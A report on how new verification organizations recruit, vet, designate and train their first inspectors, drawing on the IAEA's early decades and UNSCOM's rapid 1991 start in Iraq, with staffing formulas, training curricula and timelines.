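# Recruiting and training the first inspectors of a new verification organization

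## What an inspector corps is and the steps in building one

An inspector corps, or inspectorate, is the group of people an organization can send to sites to check whether a party is keeping a commitment. Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence of compliance, also draws on declarations, cameras and seals, but someone still has to compare a plant's records with the plant itself and question its manager. A new verification organization starts with nobody who can do this. It must recruit, vet and train inspectors and get the states they will visit to accept them, often while governments are still arguing over the rules. A body verifying an agreement on advanced AI would start from the same position.

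Most of the relevant experience comes from four organizations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It came into being on 29 July 1957, when its *Statute* (1956) took effect. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small reactor in Norway, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

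The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in April 1991, when the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire with Iraq after the Gulf War. Its mandate covered Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, while the IAEA was responsible for the nuclear programme.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its member states destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. It carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997 and, according to the OPCW's *About Us*, has 193 member states.

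The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM under a Security Council resolution of 17 December 1999. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002), it took over UNSCOM's task in Iraq, but its staff were UN employees.

### From mandate to first inspection

A corps needs legal authority and a budget before it can offer contracts. A Security Council resolution can supply the authority within days. The Council passed the resolution that led to UNSCOM on 3 April 1991, and by 1 May the commission had a chairman and 20 other members. A treaty takes longer because it binds nobody until it enters into force, often after a set number of ratifications and a waiting period. Meanwhile, states can create a preparatory commission, a temporary body that sets up the organization. *Factors Involved in Determining Verification Inspectorate Personnel and Resource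 Requirements* (1988), a Canadian government paper for the Geneva conference negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, makes the case for doing so. Canada wanted states to exchange data on their facilities before the treaty took effect, so that trained people and equipment would be ready on the first day.

Job descriptions come next, and they depend on what the agreement allows inspectors to do. Canada worked from the draft treaty, listing 21 activities, from weighing items to interviewing plant staff, and the skills each one requires. For instance, checking a company's reports against its plant records requires someone who knows the process and how a plant could divert material from it. Canada then used the skills to identify the occupations needed, which were chemical, industrial and process engineers, analytical chemists, toxicologists, industrial hygienists and specialists in accounting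 for materials, with interpreters and technicians in support.

The kind of inspector an organization needs changes with its inspection rules. The Government of the Netherlands' *Size and Structure of a Chemical Disarmament Inspectorate* (1984) contrasted inspectors who live beside a plant that destroys weapons with inspectors who make short visits to civilian factories. Resident inspectors would do routine work in remote and hazardous places, so the Dutch considered motivation their most important quality. Visiting inspectors would have only a few days to spot clues in an unfamiliar plant, which takes inventiveness and long experience of the industry.

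Selection must then take account of geographical distribution, the rule that an international organization should draw its staff from many member states. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives priority to competence and integrity but requires "due regard" to a wide geographical spread. It also restricts inspectors' posts to citizens of states that have joined the treaty. An excellent candidate whose government has not ratified is therefore ineligible, and a recruiter working before entry into force cannot be sure which governments will have ratified in time.

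Vetting means checking a candidate's competence, health, integrity, loyalties and conflicts of interest before appointment. The organization may then have to vouch for the result. Under the rules in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors*, for example, the Director General sends the state a written certification of the proposed inspector's qualifications. Canada proposed a Quality Assurance Unit inside the inspectorate to act as an examination board and to control the quality of the work afterwards. It recognized that the unit would need the same rare, highly experienced people as the inspection teams, and that somebody would have to choose the unit's first members without its help.

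Designation is the step by which an inspected state learns the name of an inspector and may accept or refuse that person. The IAEA's practice rests on consent. Under the IAEA model safeguards agreement, the agency proposes somebody else when a state objects, and only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to its Board of Governors. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, silence counts as consent, and the clock is strict:

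- Within 30 days of entry into force, the OPCW's secretariat must send every member state the names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience of its proposed inspectors.
- Each state then has 30 days from acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it, with or without a reason. In the same 30 days it must issue visas valid for at least two years.
- A state may object to an inspector later, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. Once it has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team.

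Because of these deadlines, a secretariat has to finish selecting its first inspectors before the treaty takes effect. If it began advertising only on that day, it could not send out names and career details within 30 days. Even with early selection, if the secretariat and the states each use their full 30 days, it takes about two months to settle the list. UNSCOM formally faced no such wait. In May 1991 Iraq agreed to unrestricted entry for the commission's personnel, and the terms that the United Nations lists give Iraq no right to reject a named inspector.

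Training gives people from different countries and careers a common way of working. Canada expected engineers and chemists either to have long experience in the chemical industry or to take a course in their speciality. It also wanted written procedures for many of the tasks, and it assumed that qualified inspectors would run the courses. A new organization has no qualified inspectors, so its first instructors must come from outside, for example from national laboratories, armed forces or an older inspectorate.

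The last step is a first inspection under an experienced team leader. Under the convention, only designated inspectors and inspection assistants may carry out verification, so a trainee cannot join a real inspection team as an observer. Trainees can take part in practice inspections, for which any willing government can open a plant. These exercises also help planners. The Government of Canada's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), the longer work behind the 1988 paper, found the necessary resources very hard to estimate without trial inspections of existing facilities.

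Many of these steps can overlap. Officials can draft job descriptions while negotiators finish the text, and can collect applications while the budget awaits approval. Vetting can continue during the early weeks of a course, at the risk of paying to train somebody who then fails the vetting. Designation can also run alongside training, unless the agreement requires inspectors to complete the course first. Other steps have a fixed order. The organization cannot sign contracts until it has money, and where the treaty restricts posts to citizens of its members, it cannot appoint candidates until their governments have joined. It should not give inspectors access to a company's secrets until they have been vetted, and they cannot carry out real inspections until they have been designated. The time to a first inspection is therefore longer than the training course but shorter than the sum of all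 the steps.

### Four sources of inspectors

An organization can fill a corps in four ways. It can hire permanent staff, who work only for it. It can take secondees, whom a government or an employer lends for a time, usually while still paying their salaries. It can accept cost-free experts, specialists who work inside the organization at a member state's expense. Or it can keep a roster of trained people who stay in their ordinary jobs and come when called for an inspection. In practice, secondees and cost-free experts can be hard to tell apart. The main difference is that a member state always pays for a cost-free expert, while a secondee may come from a company or a university, which can share the cost with the organization.

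| Source | Speed | Cost to the organization | Independence | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Slow: competition, vetting, relocation | Full salary, benefits and training | Strongest | Good, until a tenure limit or a better offer ends the job |
| Secondees | Fast, if the lender agrees | Low or shared | Weaker: most expect to return to the lender | Poor: experience goes home with them |
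| Cost-free experts | Fast for a particular gap | Little or no salary | Weaker: one government pays | Poor, unless they train permanent staff |
| Roster | Slow to build, quick to call up | Courses, refreshers and pay for each mission | Mixed: members keep another employer | Fair, if members serve often |

The United Nations estimated that the aircraft, equipment, facilities and experts that governments gave UNSCOM were worth about twice what the commission spent in cash. But a government that pays for an inspector also chooses whom to send and when to recall them, and states that can spare specialists will tend to fill the posts.

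In October 1987 Canada expected that senior people from industry and leading research establishments would most likely join on temporary leave, with compensation, under agreements between the organization, the employer and the employee. The employers would gain prestige and the knowledge their people brought back. By March 1988 Canada saw such loans as a measure for the early stages and a career service of international civil servants as the main objective. It also warned that loans could have serious implications for confidentiality. This concern is sound, because the knowledge a chemical company hopes to gain from a loan may include what its employee saw inside a competitor's plant.

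A career service may struggle to keep established specialists because, as Canada acknowledged, the job might be "rather repetitive, boring and frustrating work." One answer was to let inspectors keep publishing research. Another was to give the inspectorate useful secondary jobs. In 1987 these included investigating unexplained epidemics and industrial accidents like the one at Bhopal in 1984. The 1988 paper limited them to helping states, on request, with matters such as the safety of their chemical industries.

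Rosters suit work that is rare and urgent. The Dutch expected few challenge inspections, which follow an accusation by another state, and saw no reason to employ people for them alone, so they suggested a standing list of experts from many countries. Canada accepted the idea of lists in 1987 but considered common training essential, so that everyone on a hastily assembled team would follow the same procedures. Under a designation rule like the convention's, states must also accept the people on a roster in advance, or the team cannot be sent quickly.

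### How many inspectors a corps needs

For inspections that begin and end, a simple formula gives a first estimate:

N = (I × T × D) ÷ F

The number of inspectors a body needs is N = I × T × D / F, where I is the number of inspections a year, T the number of inspectors on each team, D the days each inspection takes, including travel and reporting, and F the field days one inspector can work in a year. A hypothetical body that plans 200 inspections a year, with teams of four and eight days per inspection, needs 200 × 4 × 8 = 6,400 inspector-days. If one inspector can work 100 such days a year, the body needs 64 inspectors.

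D and F must count the same kind of day. The Dutch paper assumed that one inspector does 40 days of inspection a year, a figure taken from existing international organizations. Using 40 instead of 100 in the example would raise the answer to 160 inspectors, but that would be wrong if the 40 days exclude travel and report-writing while the eight days include them. If only three of the eight days are spent on site, the calculation becomes 200 × 4 × 3 ÷ 40, which gives 60 inspectors, close to the original answer.

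The Dutch applied this reasoning to the chemical industry. They assumed that 500 plants could make banned chemicals but declared that they did not, and that three inspectors would visit each plant for three days about once every three years. This came to 1,500 inspector-days a year, or 30 to 40 inspectors. Another 50 plants making such chemicals for permitted purposes would require 10 to 15 more inspectors.

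Staffing for round-the-clock presence is calculated differently, by multiplying the number of posts by the number of people needed to keep one post filled. The Dutch foresaw six large destruction plants with two inspectors always on duty and nine smaller ones with one, which makes 21 posts. Allowing three to five people per post, they estimated a need for 60 to 100 inspectors. The lower end looks optimistic, because three people covering a 168-hour week would each have to work 56 hours, with no allowance for holidays or illness.

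In all, the Dutch estimated that the organization would need about 50 permanent inspectors with 90 support staff, plus another 75 to 115 inspectors for roughly the first ten years, while states destroyed their stockpiles.

Canada cited these Dutch estimates in 1988 but declined to give its own because the treaty text was still too vague. It listed ten factors instead, most of which fit the formula. The number of facilities and the frequency of visits determine I. The size and complexity of a site and the inspectors' tasks there determine T and D. Inspectors travel less when sites are close together, and time spent on reports reduces their time in the field. Training, challenge inspections and budget limits fall outside the formula and need a separate allowance. *The Chemical Weapons Convention and the international inspectorate* (1990), a follow-up from Canada's Department of External Affairs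 and International Trade, studied the question quantitatively.

Canada also expected the number of inspectors to peak just after entry into force and to level off after about ten years. A new organization would then need its largest corps when it has the least experience of recruiting one. On the Dutch figures, it would have 125 to 165 inspectors in the first decade and about 50 afterwards. This drop favours starting with inspectors on fixed-term contracts or on loan, even though their knowledge would be lost when they leave, because most of the first posts would not last beyond the first decade.

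The organization must also replace inspectors who leave before the work runs out. To keep the corps at a steady size, it must hire each year the number of inspectors divided by their average years of service. For the 64 inspectors in the example, that means about 13 hires a year if they stay five years on average, or eight if they stay eight years. The organization must also pay trainees before they can inspect. With 13 hires a year and six months of training, six or seven people are in training at any time, so it pays about 70 people to keep 64 in service. Canada had this delay in mind when it suggested "back-up inspectors" in case training programmes proved long.

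The rule describes an average, and a first corps departs from it because its members arrive together. If all 64 join in the same year on five-year contracts, and a tenure limit (a cap on years of service) forbids renewal, the organization may hire almost nobody for four years and then lose everyone in the fifth. Giving the first intake contracts of different lengths spreads out the departures, but the organization has to set those lengths before anyone signs.

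## The IAEA from 1957 to 1986: inspectors trained on the job

The IAEA acquired the legal power to inspect in July 1957 but did not use it until February 1962. Member states disagreed about whether the agency should inspect at all, and the few specialists it employed had no rules to apply and no plants to visit. These problems, rather than slow hiring, caused the delay. The agency ran short of inspectors only after 1975, when the nuclear industries of Western Europe and Japan came under inspection faster than it could recruit and train people.

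### A division with nothing to inspect

In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the IAEA do without a safeguards division for the time being ("safeguards" is the agency's word for its checks against military use). The Board of Governors, which represents the member states, rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6, according to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). A month later the Director General, Sterling Cole, appointed a Canadian physicist, Roger Smith, as the division's head and first member. William Barton, then Canada's deputy governor, recalled in the IAEA's collection of memoirs, *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), that the Board had long discussions before agreeing on a name, because members saw the post as political.

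Carlos Büchler, the first person the agency designated as a safeguards inspector, contributed another chapter. He was an Argentine telecommunications engineer who had later studied nuclear engineering in Norway and the United States and worked on research and training reactors at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. He arrived in Vienna in July 1959, expecting to stay for two years. His experience was in heat transfer and reactor design, whereas safeguards consisted largely of accounting for nuclear material. This worried him until he discovered that only one of the division's five professionals had direct experience of such work, which made the group, he wrote, "true amateurs."

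He warned that he was relying mainly on memory, but the outline is sound. In his history *IAEA safeguards* (1987), Grumm, a former head of the safeguards department, also counts five professionals in 1959, along with two secretaries. None of them was an inspector, and they had no separate budget, no agreements in force or under negotiation, and no facilities to check.

The division spent its time drafting rules, which Büchler considered more a legal and political task than a technical one. Its technical work was weak. At one staff meeting a senior colleague declared that an implosion bomb was impossible because metals cannot be compressed, although the United States had dropped such a bomb on Nagasaki 14 years earlier. Some staff went home or moved to other departments, and Büchler spent part of his time on missions for the agency's technical assistance programme. A new organization that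 hires specialists long before it has work for them can lose them, and drafting documents does not teach those who stay how to inspect.

### The 1961 rules on inspectors

The Board approved the first safeguards rules in January 1961. In June, after 18 months of discussion, it added the Inspectors' Document, which set out how the agency would appoint inspectors and what they could do in a country. A government had to approve each inspector and could withdraw its approval at any time, although repeated refusals could go to the Board. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of an inspection, except after an incident that called for a special inspection. The notice had to name the inspectors and give the time and place of their arrival and the items they would examine. The state could choose their route and have its own officials accompany them.

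Fischer attributes these restrictions to governments' alarm at letting foreigners into some of their most advanced research and industry. The governments feared espionage and resented that the countries with the largest nuclear programmes would be exempt.

The Board also ruled that every inspector must be a full-time IAEA official. This excluded national officials on secondment and ruled out a roster. UNSCOM, by contrast, later relied on experts lent by governments. The Board had to approve each appointment. According to Fischer, it never refused one, but governors often complained that too few inspectors came from developing countries.

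In 1971, somewhat looser procedures replaced the Inspectors' Document for states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which had taken effect in 1970. Governments kept their right to refuse individuals, and by the mid-1970s they were using it against whole nationalities. In September 1976 Sigvard Eklund, Cole's successor, appealed to member states to accept inspectors "irrespective of their nationality". He described cases in which country A accepted inspectors from country B while B refused those from A. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, a study from about the same time by the American consultancy Stieff Research and Development Co., gives language and politics as the usual grounds for refusal.

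Five years later the practice was still spreading. In *The Implementation of International Nuclear Safeguards*, Finley (1981) testified to the US Senate for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that some states rejected entire categories of inspectors on political, linguistic or nationalistic grounds. In the Director General's view, these refusals provoked retaliation, distorted recruitment and prevented the agency from using its inspectors efficiently.

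A state's refusal to accept some inspectors can affect whom an agency recruits. Suppose an agency has 40 inspectors and a state with many plants will accept only ten. Those ten must do all the work there, even if the other 30 are idle. The agency then has a reason to hire more people of the nationalities that the state accepts, even if better candidates apply from elsewhere. Neither Eklund nor Finley said how many refusals there were, so the size of the loss is unknown.

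Rich countries were also unhappy with the mix of nationalities among the inspectors. On 1 March 1976, three of the 43 inspectors in the division that carried out inspections were American (7 per cent), while Americans held about 18 per cent of professional posts in the IAEA as a whole. Stieff Research and Development Co. considered the low number of Americans a problem because the division needed technically strong and committed staff.

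### Learning in other countries' reactors

With the Inspectors' Document in place, the agency could inspect, but exemptions removed its first opportunities. Japan obtained an exemption for the uranium it had received through the agency. Norway requested one for a small research reactor, NORA, because its power was below the three-megawatt limit. The agency agreed on condition that it could first verify the reactor's design and power. In February 1962 Büchler and the director of the safeguards division went to Norway to do so. The check was technically simple, and the reactor needed no further inspections afterward.

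The United States provided practice on a larger scale by volunteering four reactors under an agreement that took effect on 1 June 1962. To gain publicity, the two sides arranged for the first inspection to begin the same day, and it lasted two weeks. Büchler's only teammate went as a consultant because he was not on the IAEA's staff and the new rules barred him from being an inspector. Büchler knew that the agreement was purely a training exercise, since the United States already had nuclear weapons and nobody expected to find a diversion there.

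He considered the training essential all the same. The US Atomic Energy Commission had been inspecting the nuclear material it supplied to other countries, and in Büchler's view its safeguards staff were the only people with extensive experience of the job. They taught the IAEA's inspectors how to audit a plant's records, take a physical inventory and account for nuclear material. The basic calculation is a balance:

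Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, a plant that starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180 should have 520 left. If inspectors find 518, two kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap may come from measurement errors, bad bookkeeping or theft by the state. To tell which, an inspector must be able to check both the books and the material, and few reactor engineers had learned to check books.

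Britain later opened its Bradwell nuclear power station for the same purpose. In August and September 1967, ten inspectors took part in an exercise at a plant in West Valley, New York, that separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. It was the IAEA's first inspection of such a plant and the first time its inspectors stayed on site. They tested the accounting procedures on ten tons of fuel. According to Fischer, less than 0.3 per cent of the material processed was unaccounted for.

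These exercises helped because the real workload was still small. At the end of 1963 the agency had eight agreements covering about 24 installations. Allan McKnight headed the safeguards department from 1964 to 1968, and Rudolf Rometsch held the post in 1969. Between 1964 and 1969 its professional staff grew from 11 to 34, or about 25 per cent a year, according to Bernard Sharpe in *Nuclear Safeguards* (1969). Sharpe was one of the recruits. He had studied physics in Liverpool and worked on ammunition production and isotope separation for the British government, then on health and safety for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. He joined the IAEA in 1964, and by 1969 he was responsible for safeguards in the Americas and Africa, while Büchler ran the section for Asia and the Pacific.

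Neither man had been an inspector before. Sharpe explained that experienced inspectors were hard to find because few countries had a national organization for controlling nuclear material that resembled the IAEA's system. Many developing countries had only a handful of experienced nuclear specialists of any kind, yet the agency wanted to recruit worldwide to avoid a corps that leaned towards one political or industrial group. It therefore hired scientists and engineers from related fields and expected to train most of them.

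The IAEA did not hold its first formal course for inspectors until 1969, seven years after its first inspection. At that time, one section of the department handled training, systems studies and technical services. By contrast, the OPCW would later start its first course before the chemical weapons treaty took effect.

### Growth from 40 to 190 inspectors

Grumm gives figures for the size of the corps and its work in each of three years. The ratios are calculated from them.

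| | 1970 | 1980 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 40 | 120 | 190 |
| All safeguards staff | 70 | 270 | about 440 |
| Main nuclear facilities under safeguards | about 84 | 410 | 485 |
| Facilities per inspector | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Inspections in the year | 172 | not given | 2,050 |
| Inspections per inspector | 4.3 | not given | 10.8 |
| Safeguards budget | about $1 million | $18 million | $38 million |

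The department added an average of eight inspectors a year in the 1970s and almost 12 a year from 1980 to 1986, although the annual growth rate fell from 11.6 to 8 per cent. The number of other staff grew faster, from three for every four inspectors in 1970 to more than five for every four in 1986. They included the people who processed data, developed equipment and evaluated inspection reports. A budget based only on the number of inspectors would therefore have been much too low.

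Inspections increased almost twelvefold between 1970 and 1986, while the number of inspectors rose less than fivefold. By the staffing formula in the previous section, each inspection therefore used about 60 per cent less of an inspector's year. Teams may have become smaller, visits may have become shorter, or inspectors may have spent more days in the field. Equipment probably helped too, since the agency was operating more than 325 automatic camera and television systems by 1986. The totals do not show how much each change contributed or whether inspections were as thorough in 1986 as in 1970.

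Growth was uneven across the 1970s, so the ten-year average is misleading. If the 40 inspectors Grumm counted in 1970 and the 43 Stieff counted in March 1976 held the same kinds of post, the corps hardly grew for over five years and then almost tripled before the end of 1980, growing by about 24 per cent a year. The two counts may not match exactly, because Stieff covers only one division, but even a moderate mismatch would leave most of the decade's growth in its last five years.

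### The shortage after 1975

The delay came despite a warning in 1969, when Sharpe estimated that the agency would need about 200 inspectors by 1973 if the NPT was then fully in operation in the countries without nuclear weapons. He called for a gradual build-up because most recruits would need training before they could work. Going from 34 professionals to 200 in four years would have required growth of more than 50 per cent a year, about twice the rate the department had achieved in the 1960s.

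The NPT came into operation more slowly than that. Five members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in April 1973. They ratified the treaty in May 1975, and the agreement took effect in February 1977. Japan ratified in June 1976, and its agreement took effect in December 1977. Some arrangements for important European plants remained unsettled until March 1979. So Sharpe's condition was not met in 1973, and the agency did not need 200 inspectors that year. It had nearly four years between signing the Euratom agreement and applying it.

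Grumm acknowledges that for a while after the ratifications the IAEA still could not recruit and train new staff fast enough to keep up with the work. There were more plants to inspect, and the work was harder because some of them handled plutonium. *Field experience of safeguards inspectors* (1981), an article in the IAEA's own journal, likewise attributes the heavier workload to the NPT and to the many plants built during the 1970s.

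The agency planned only a modest increase in staff compared with the coming increase in work. The department had 102 professional posts in 1976, 111 in 1977 and an expected 122 in 1978, an increase of about a fifth over the two years in which the European and Japanese agreements took effect. By Grumm's figures, the number of facilities per inspector rose by more than 60 per cent between 1970 and 1980, then fell as hiring caught up.

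Fasick (1976), summarizing a GAO report of July 1975 for a Senate committee, listed "obtaining and training qualified inspectors" among five problems facing the agency. The others concerned the accounting records of member states, measuring instruments, the sharing of costs and differences between agreements. By December 1981 the agency had roughly three times as many inspectors as in 1976, but Finley told senators that month that the number had not kept pace with the work and that the basic problems of 1975 persisted.

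The GAO's findings support Grumm's account but are not fully independent of it, because the GAO's auditors interviewed IAEA officials. Neither testimony gave the size of the shortage. The auditors also could not judge the inspectors by their results because, as Fasick pointed out, the agency withheld inspection results from member states to protect commercial secrets. In another report, *U.S. International Nuclear Safeguards Rights*, the GAO complained that the United States lacked the information to determine how effective the inspections were. There is good evidence of a shortage, but how it affected the quality of inspections is a matter of judgment.

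Money became the main limit only later. In 1976 some officials told Stieff Research and Development Co. that a lack of political support would restrict safeguards more than a lack of funds. The department was still filling vacancies at the end of the decade, so it kept growing even though new plants were coming under safeguards more slowly. Then, according to Grumm, budget restrictions stopped its growth before it reached the capacity it considered necessary. Part of the reason was how members shared the cost. To protect poorer countries, the agency had largely frozen their contributions to safeguards, and Finley found that 74 of its 110 members together paid less than 2 per cent of the bill. Safeguards rose from about 10 per cent of the IAEA's budget in 1970 to 35 per cent in 1986, and many members would have preferred to spend more on technical assistance.

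### The training unit of 1980

The department created a Safeguards Training Unit in February 1980, when most of the decade's new inspectors had probably already arrived. Pontes, Bates and Dixon, in *La capacitación de los inspectores del Organismo* (1981), describe how it worked. The unit reported directly to the head of the department. It asked the inspection divisions what their people needed to do, assessed what each trainee already knew and designed courses to cover the difference. It then revised the courses after talking to students, observing them and testing them.

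Inspectors started with simple plants and moved on to complex ones as they gained experience. Power reactors are relatively easy to inspect because their fuel comes in separate assemblies that an inspector can count. Fuel factories and reprocessing plants handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, so inspectors there have to take samples, measure them and decide whether any discrepancy is larger than normal measurement error.

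| First-year course | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and self-study | 1 week | Overview of IAEA safeguards |
| Introductory course, part I | 8 weeks | Enough theory and practice to inspect a simple plant, such as a power station |
| Introductory course, part II | 2 weeks | Auditing, sampling plans and data analysis for plants that handle loose material |
| Computer database | 1 week | Finding safeguards data at a terminal |
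| Basic non-destructive measurement | 1 week | Measuring nuclear material without taking it apart |
| Fuel fabrication plants | 1 week | How these plants are built and operate |
| Reprocessing plants | 1 week | How these plants are built and operate |

A new inspector took the eight-week part soon after arrival and then went on some inspections. The two-week part followed once the inspector had settled into a section and seen plant records and measurements in practice. The two short courses on the database and on measurement came within four months of the first part. In all, the first year included 15 weeks of study. In the second year, inspectors who needed it could study advanced statistics, accounting in complex plants and new measuring techniques, and carry out full practice inspections. The unit considered inspectors experienced once they had completed the basic training and a reasonable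 number of inspections.

*Exercises for use in Training of inspectors and other Safeguards Professionals* (Dixon and O'Hara, 1981) describes two sets of practical exercises for newcomers. In the first, students worked with the record systems of different plants and calculated material balances like the one above. In the second, they planned samples, simulated data collection and looked for anomalies. Dixon and O'Hara, who both worked for the IAEA, judged the method effective, but this was the trainers' own assessment. A comparison with inspectors who had learned only on the job would have been more convincing.

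The unit was busy from the start, recording 512 attendances at 21 courses between February 1980 and March 1981. Inspectors accounted for 264 of these, an average of just over two courses for each of the roughly 120 inspectors in service. Most of the other participants were safeguards staff in other jobs. The courses also included 69 people from member states, because accurate national records make an inspector's work easier.

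Instructors and equipment were always scarce. The unit installed a television system to record lectures and demonstrations, so that inspectors who were travelling could watch them later and experts who spent only a few days in Vienna could still teach future classes. The trainers thought live lessons were better, but the tapes made the programme less dependent on who was available.

### What member states supplied

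The agency could not have taught this curriculum in Vienna alone, because it had no reactors or plutonium plants there to practise on. Governments offered courses at their own sites:

- The United States taught new inspectors measurement techniques at Los Alamos, its nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.
- The Soviet Union and East Germany held complete practice inspections for new inspectors, the former at the Novovoronezh nuclear power station.
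- Britain taught experienced inspectors about plants handling loose material at Springfields and Windscale.
- Canada taught experienced inspectors about its Candu reactors and the device that counts their fuel bundles.

The host government usually paid for everything, including flights and living expenses. Both Cold War blocs took part, which reduced the risk that inspectors would learn only one side's methods and equipment.

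The United States was the largest donor, according to the GAO. In 1976 President Ford promised $1 million a year for five years to cover needs that the regular budget could not meet in time, but the programme provided about $23 million from 1977 to 1981. Other American safeguards programmes spent about $31 million more. Finley considered better inspector training and better data processing the two most noteworthy results. Most of the new equipment was still being tested and was not yet used in routine inspections.

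The programme also paid for "cost-free experts", specialists who worked for the agency at no cost to it. One of them designed and installed the training unit's television system over about 18 months. Others worked on equipment and on studies of how to inspect particular plants. The agency could therefore use borrowed specialists without breaking its rule that inspectors be full-time officials. Finley warned that the IAEA was becoming too dependent on American support and could lose its international character. If the United States had ended its programme, the agency would have had to find money for training just as its budget was tightening.

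### Contracts and the loss of experience

Inspectors took a long time to train, so they were hard to replace. In 1976 Stieff Research and Development Co. argued that hiring and keeping inspectors deserved as much attention as law, technology and money, because the inspectors would probably determine whether safeguards succeeded. It proposed a fixed probationary period, after which the department could offer good inspectors a long-term contract and a career. It also argued that the department should be free to dismiss poor inspectors without the political pressure that often followed dismissals in international organizations. Promotion and pay also needed attention, it said, because inspectors' duties differed from those of other IAEA staff.

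Low morale might also lead inspectors to leave, and better contracts could not have fixed all of its causes. Inspectors travelled for long periods, sometimes in dangerous conditions, and had to believe that the work mattered. Stieff reported that the weak American and Soviet response to India's nuclear test in May 1974 had deeply affected the staff.

The United States tried to improve the recruitment of Americans to the IAEA. In *The International Safeguards Profession*, Sanders (1986) describes how American officials watched for IAEA vacancies, tried to predict future ones and advertised them early enough to find good applicants. They also sent candidates and their spouses to the Foreign Service Institute, the State Department's training school, to prepare them for life abroad. Even so, Sanders calls attracting qualified Americans a challenge.

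The IAEA could easily have needed more recruits to replace departing inspectors than to expand the corps. Under the replacement rule in the previous section, a corps of 190 would have needed 38 new people a year if we assume inspectors stayed five years on average, or 19 if we assume ten. The corps grew by only about 12 a year from 1980 to 1986.

Careers at the agency varied widely in length. Büchler originally came for two years, but he accepted an extension in 1961, stayed in safeguards for 28 years and retired in 1987 as a division director. Hans Blix, then Director General, wrote in his preface to Fischer's history that rapid staff turnover made an international organization especially likely to forget its past. The 1980 training programme placed many of its advanced courses in the second year of an inspector's first contract, so anyone who left after two years would have finished them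 shortly before leaving.

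## UNSCOM from 1991 to 1999: experts lent by governments

UNSCOM sent chemical weapons inspectors into Iraq 67 days after the Security Council resolution that led to its creation, whereas the IAEA took more than four years from its founding to carry out its first inspection. UNSCOM had almost no inspectors of its own, so governments lent it experts, usually for one mission. The loans saved months of recruitment, but UNSCOM also had legal powers and a supply of weapons specialists that few new organizations could expect. Its dependence on a few governments later exposed it to accusations of spying.

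### The first 67 days

The dates below come from UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*; the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history written by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC; and a British minister's answer in Hansard (1991), the UK Parliament's record.

| 1991 | Event | Days after the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | The Security Council adopts Resolution 687 | 0 |
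| 6 April | Iraq accepts it | 3 |
| 18 April | Iraq submits its first declaration of weapons | 15 |
| 14 May | The agreement on inspectors' rights and privileges takes effect | 41 |
| May | The IAEA makes the first nuclear inspection, with UNSCOM's support | 58 at most |
| 9 June | UNSCOM begins its first chemical inspection | 67 |
| 17 October | UNSCOM and the IAEA have made 19 inspections | 197 |

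UNMOVIC dates the first nuclear inspection to May without giving the day, but any day in May was before UNSCOM's own first mission. The 14 May agreement let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy records, interview people, take samples and fly over sites. According to UNMOVIC, the two sides agreed on it that day and finalized it on 18 May.

A few UN officials, mainly from the Department for Disarmament Affairs, opened an office in New York in April. By May the Secretary-General had appointed Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, as executive chairman and Robert Gallucci, an American, as his deputy. They and their colleagues studied Iraq's declarations and planned the first missions while the agreement was still being negotiated. According to Bailey's *Chemical Weapons Inspections*, the June team went to survey Al Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant.

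Nineteen inspections in about five months is a rate of roughly 45 a year. If each took 16 people, like the team described below, and two weeks of each person's time, including preparation, a permanent corps would have needed about 100 inspectors. This estimate uses the staffing formula given earlier, with 100 field days per inspector (45 × 16 × 14 ÷ 100). UNSCOM's headquarters had at most a dozen officers and experts in its first months.

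### How Ekeus put teams together

Ekeus had chaired the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1984 and 1987. Diplomats brought advisers from their countries' defence laboratories, and he came to know these advisers well. In interviews for the Yale-UN Oral History Project, published as *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), he described the world's chemical weapons experts as a small club and claimed to know practically all of them. He could therefore skip much of the vetting that a recruiter without these contacts would have had to do, and ask a government for a particular person whose skill and temperament he had already seen.

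He also expected the job to be short. He told the interviewers that he had planned for six months because he assumed Iraq would cooperate, since it could sell its oil again once it gave up its weapons. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed him for *Disarming Iraq?* (2004), gives his estimate as 12 months. On either estimate, borrowing people for a few weeks at a time looked more sensible than building a career service.

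UNSCOM designed each team for a particular list of sites. In New York, a small group of specialists for each type of weapon compared Iraq's declarations with aerial photographs and other information, then proposed three to six places to inspect. The group chose a team leader early, often from its own members, and UNSCOM asked governments for the other experts. For Al Muthanna, which coalition aircraft had bombed heavily, Ekeus wanted chemists to take samples, specialists who could recognize a chemical warhead, experts in protection against gas, a medical team and people who could deal with unexploded bombs.

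The leader received instructions in New York and met the team in Bahrain, where UNSCOM opened a field office in the summer of 1991. The members trained together there and tested their detectors, masks and protective suits. They usually spent one to two weeks in Iraq and returned to Bahrain to write their report. The leader was responsible for its conclusions, but UNSCOM tried to require members who disagreed to include their objections. The leader then briefed the New York staff, who used the findings to plan the next mission.

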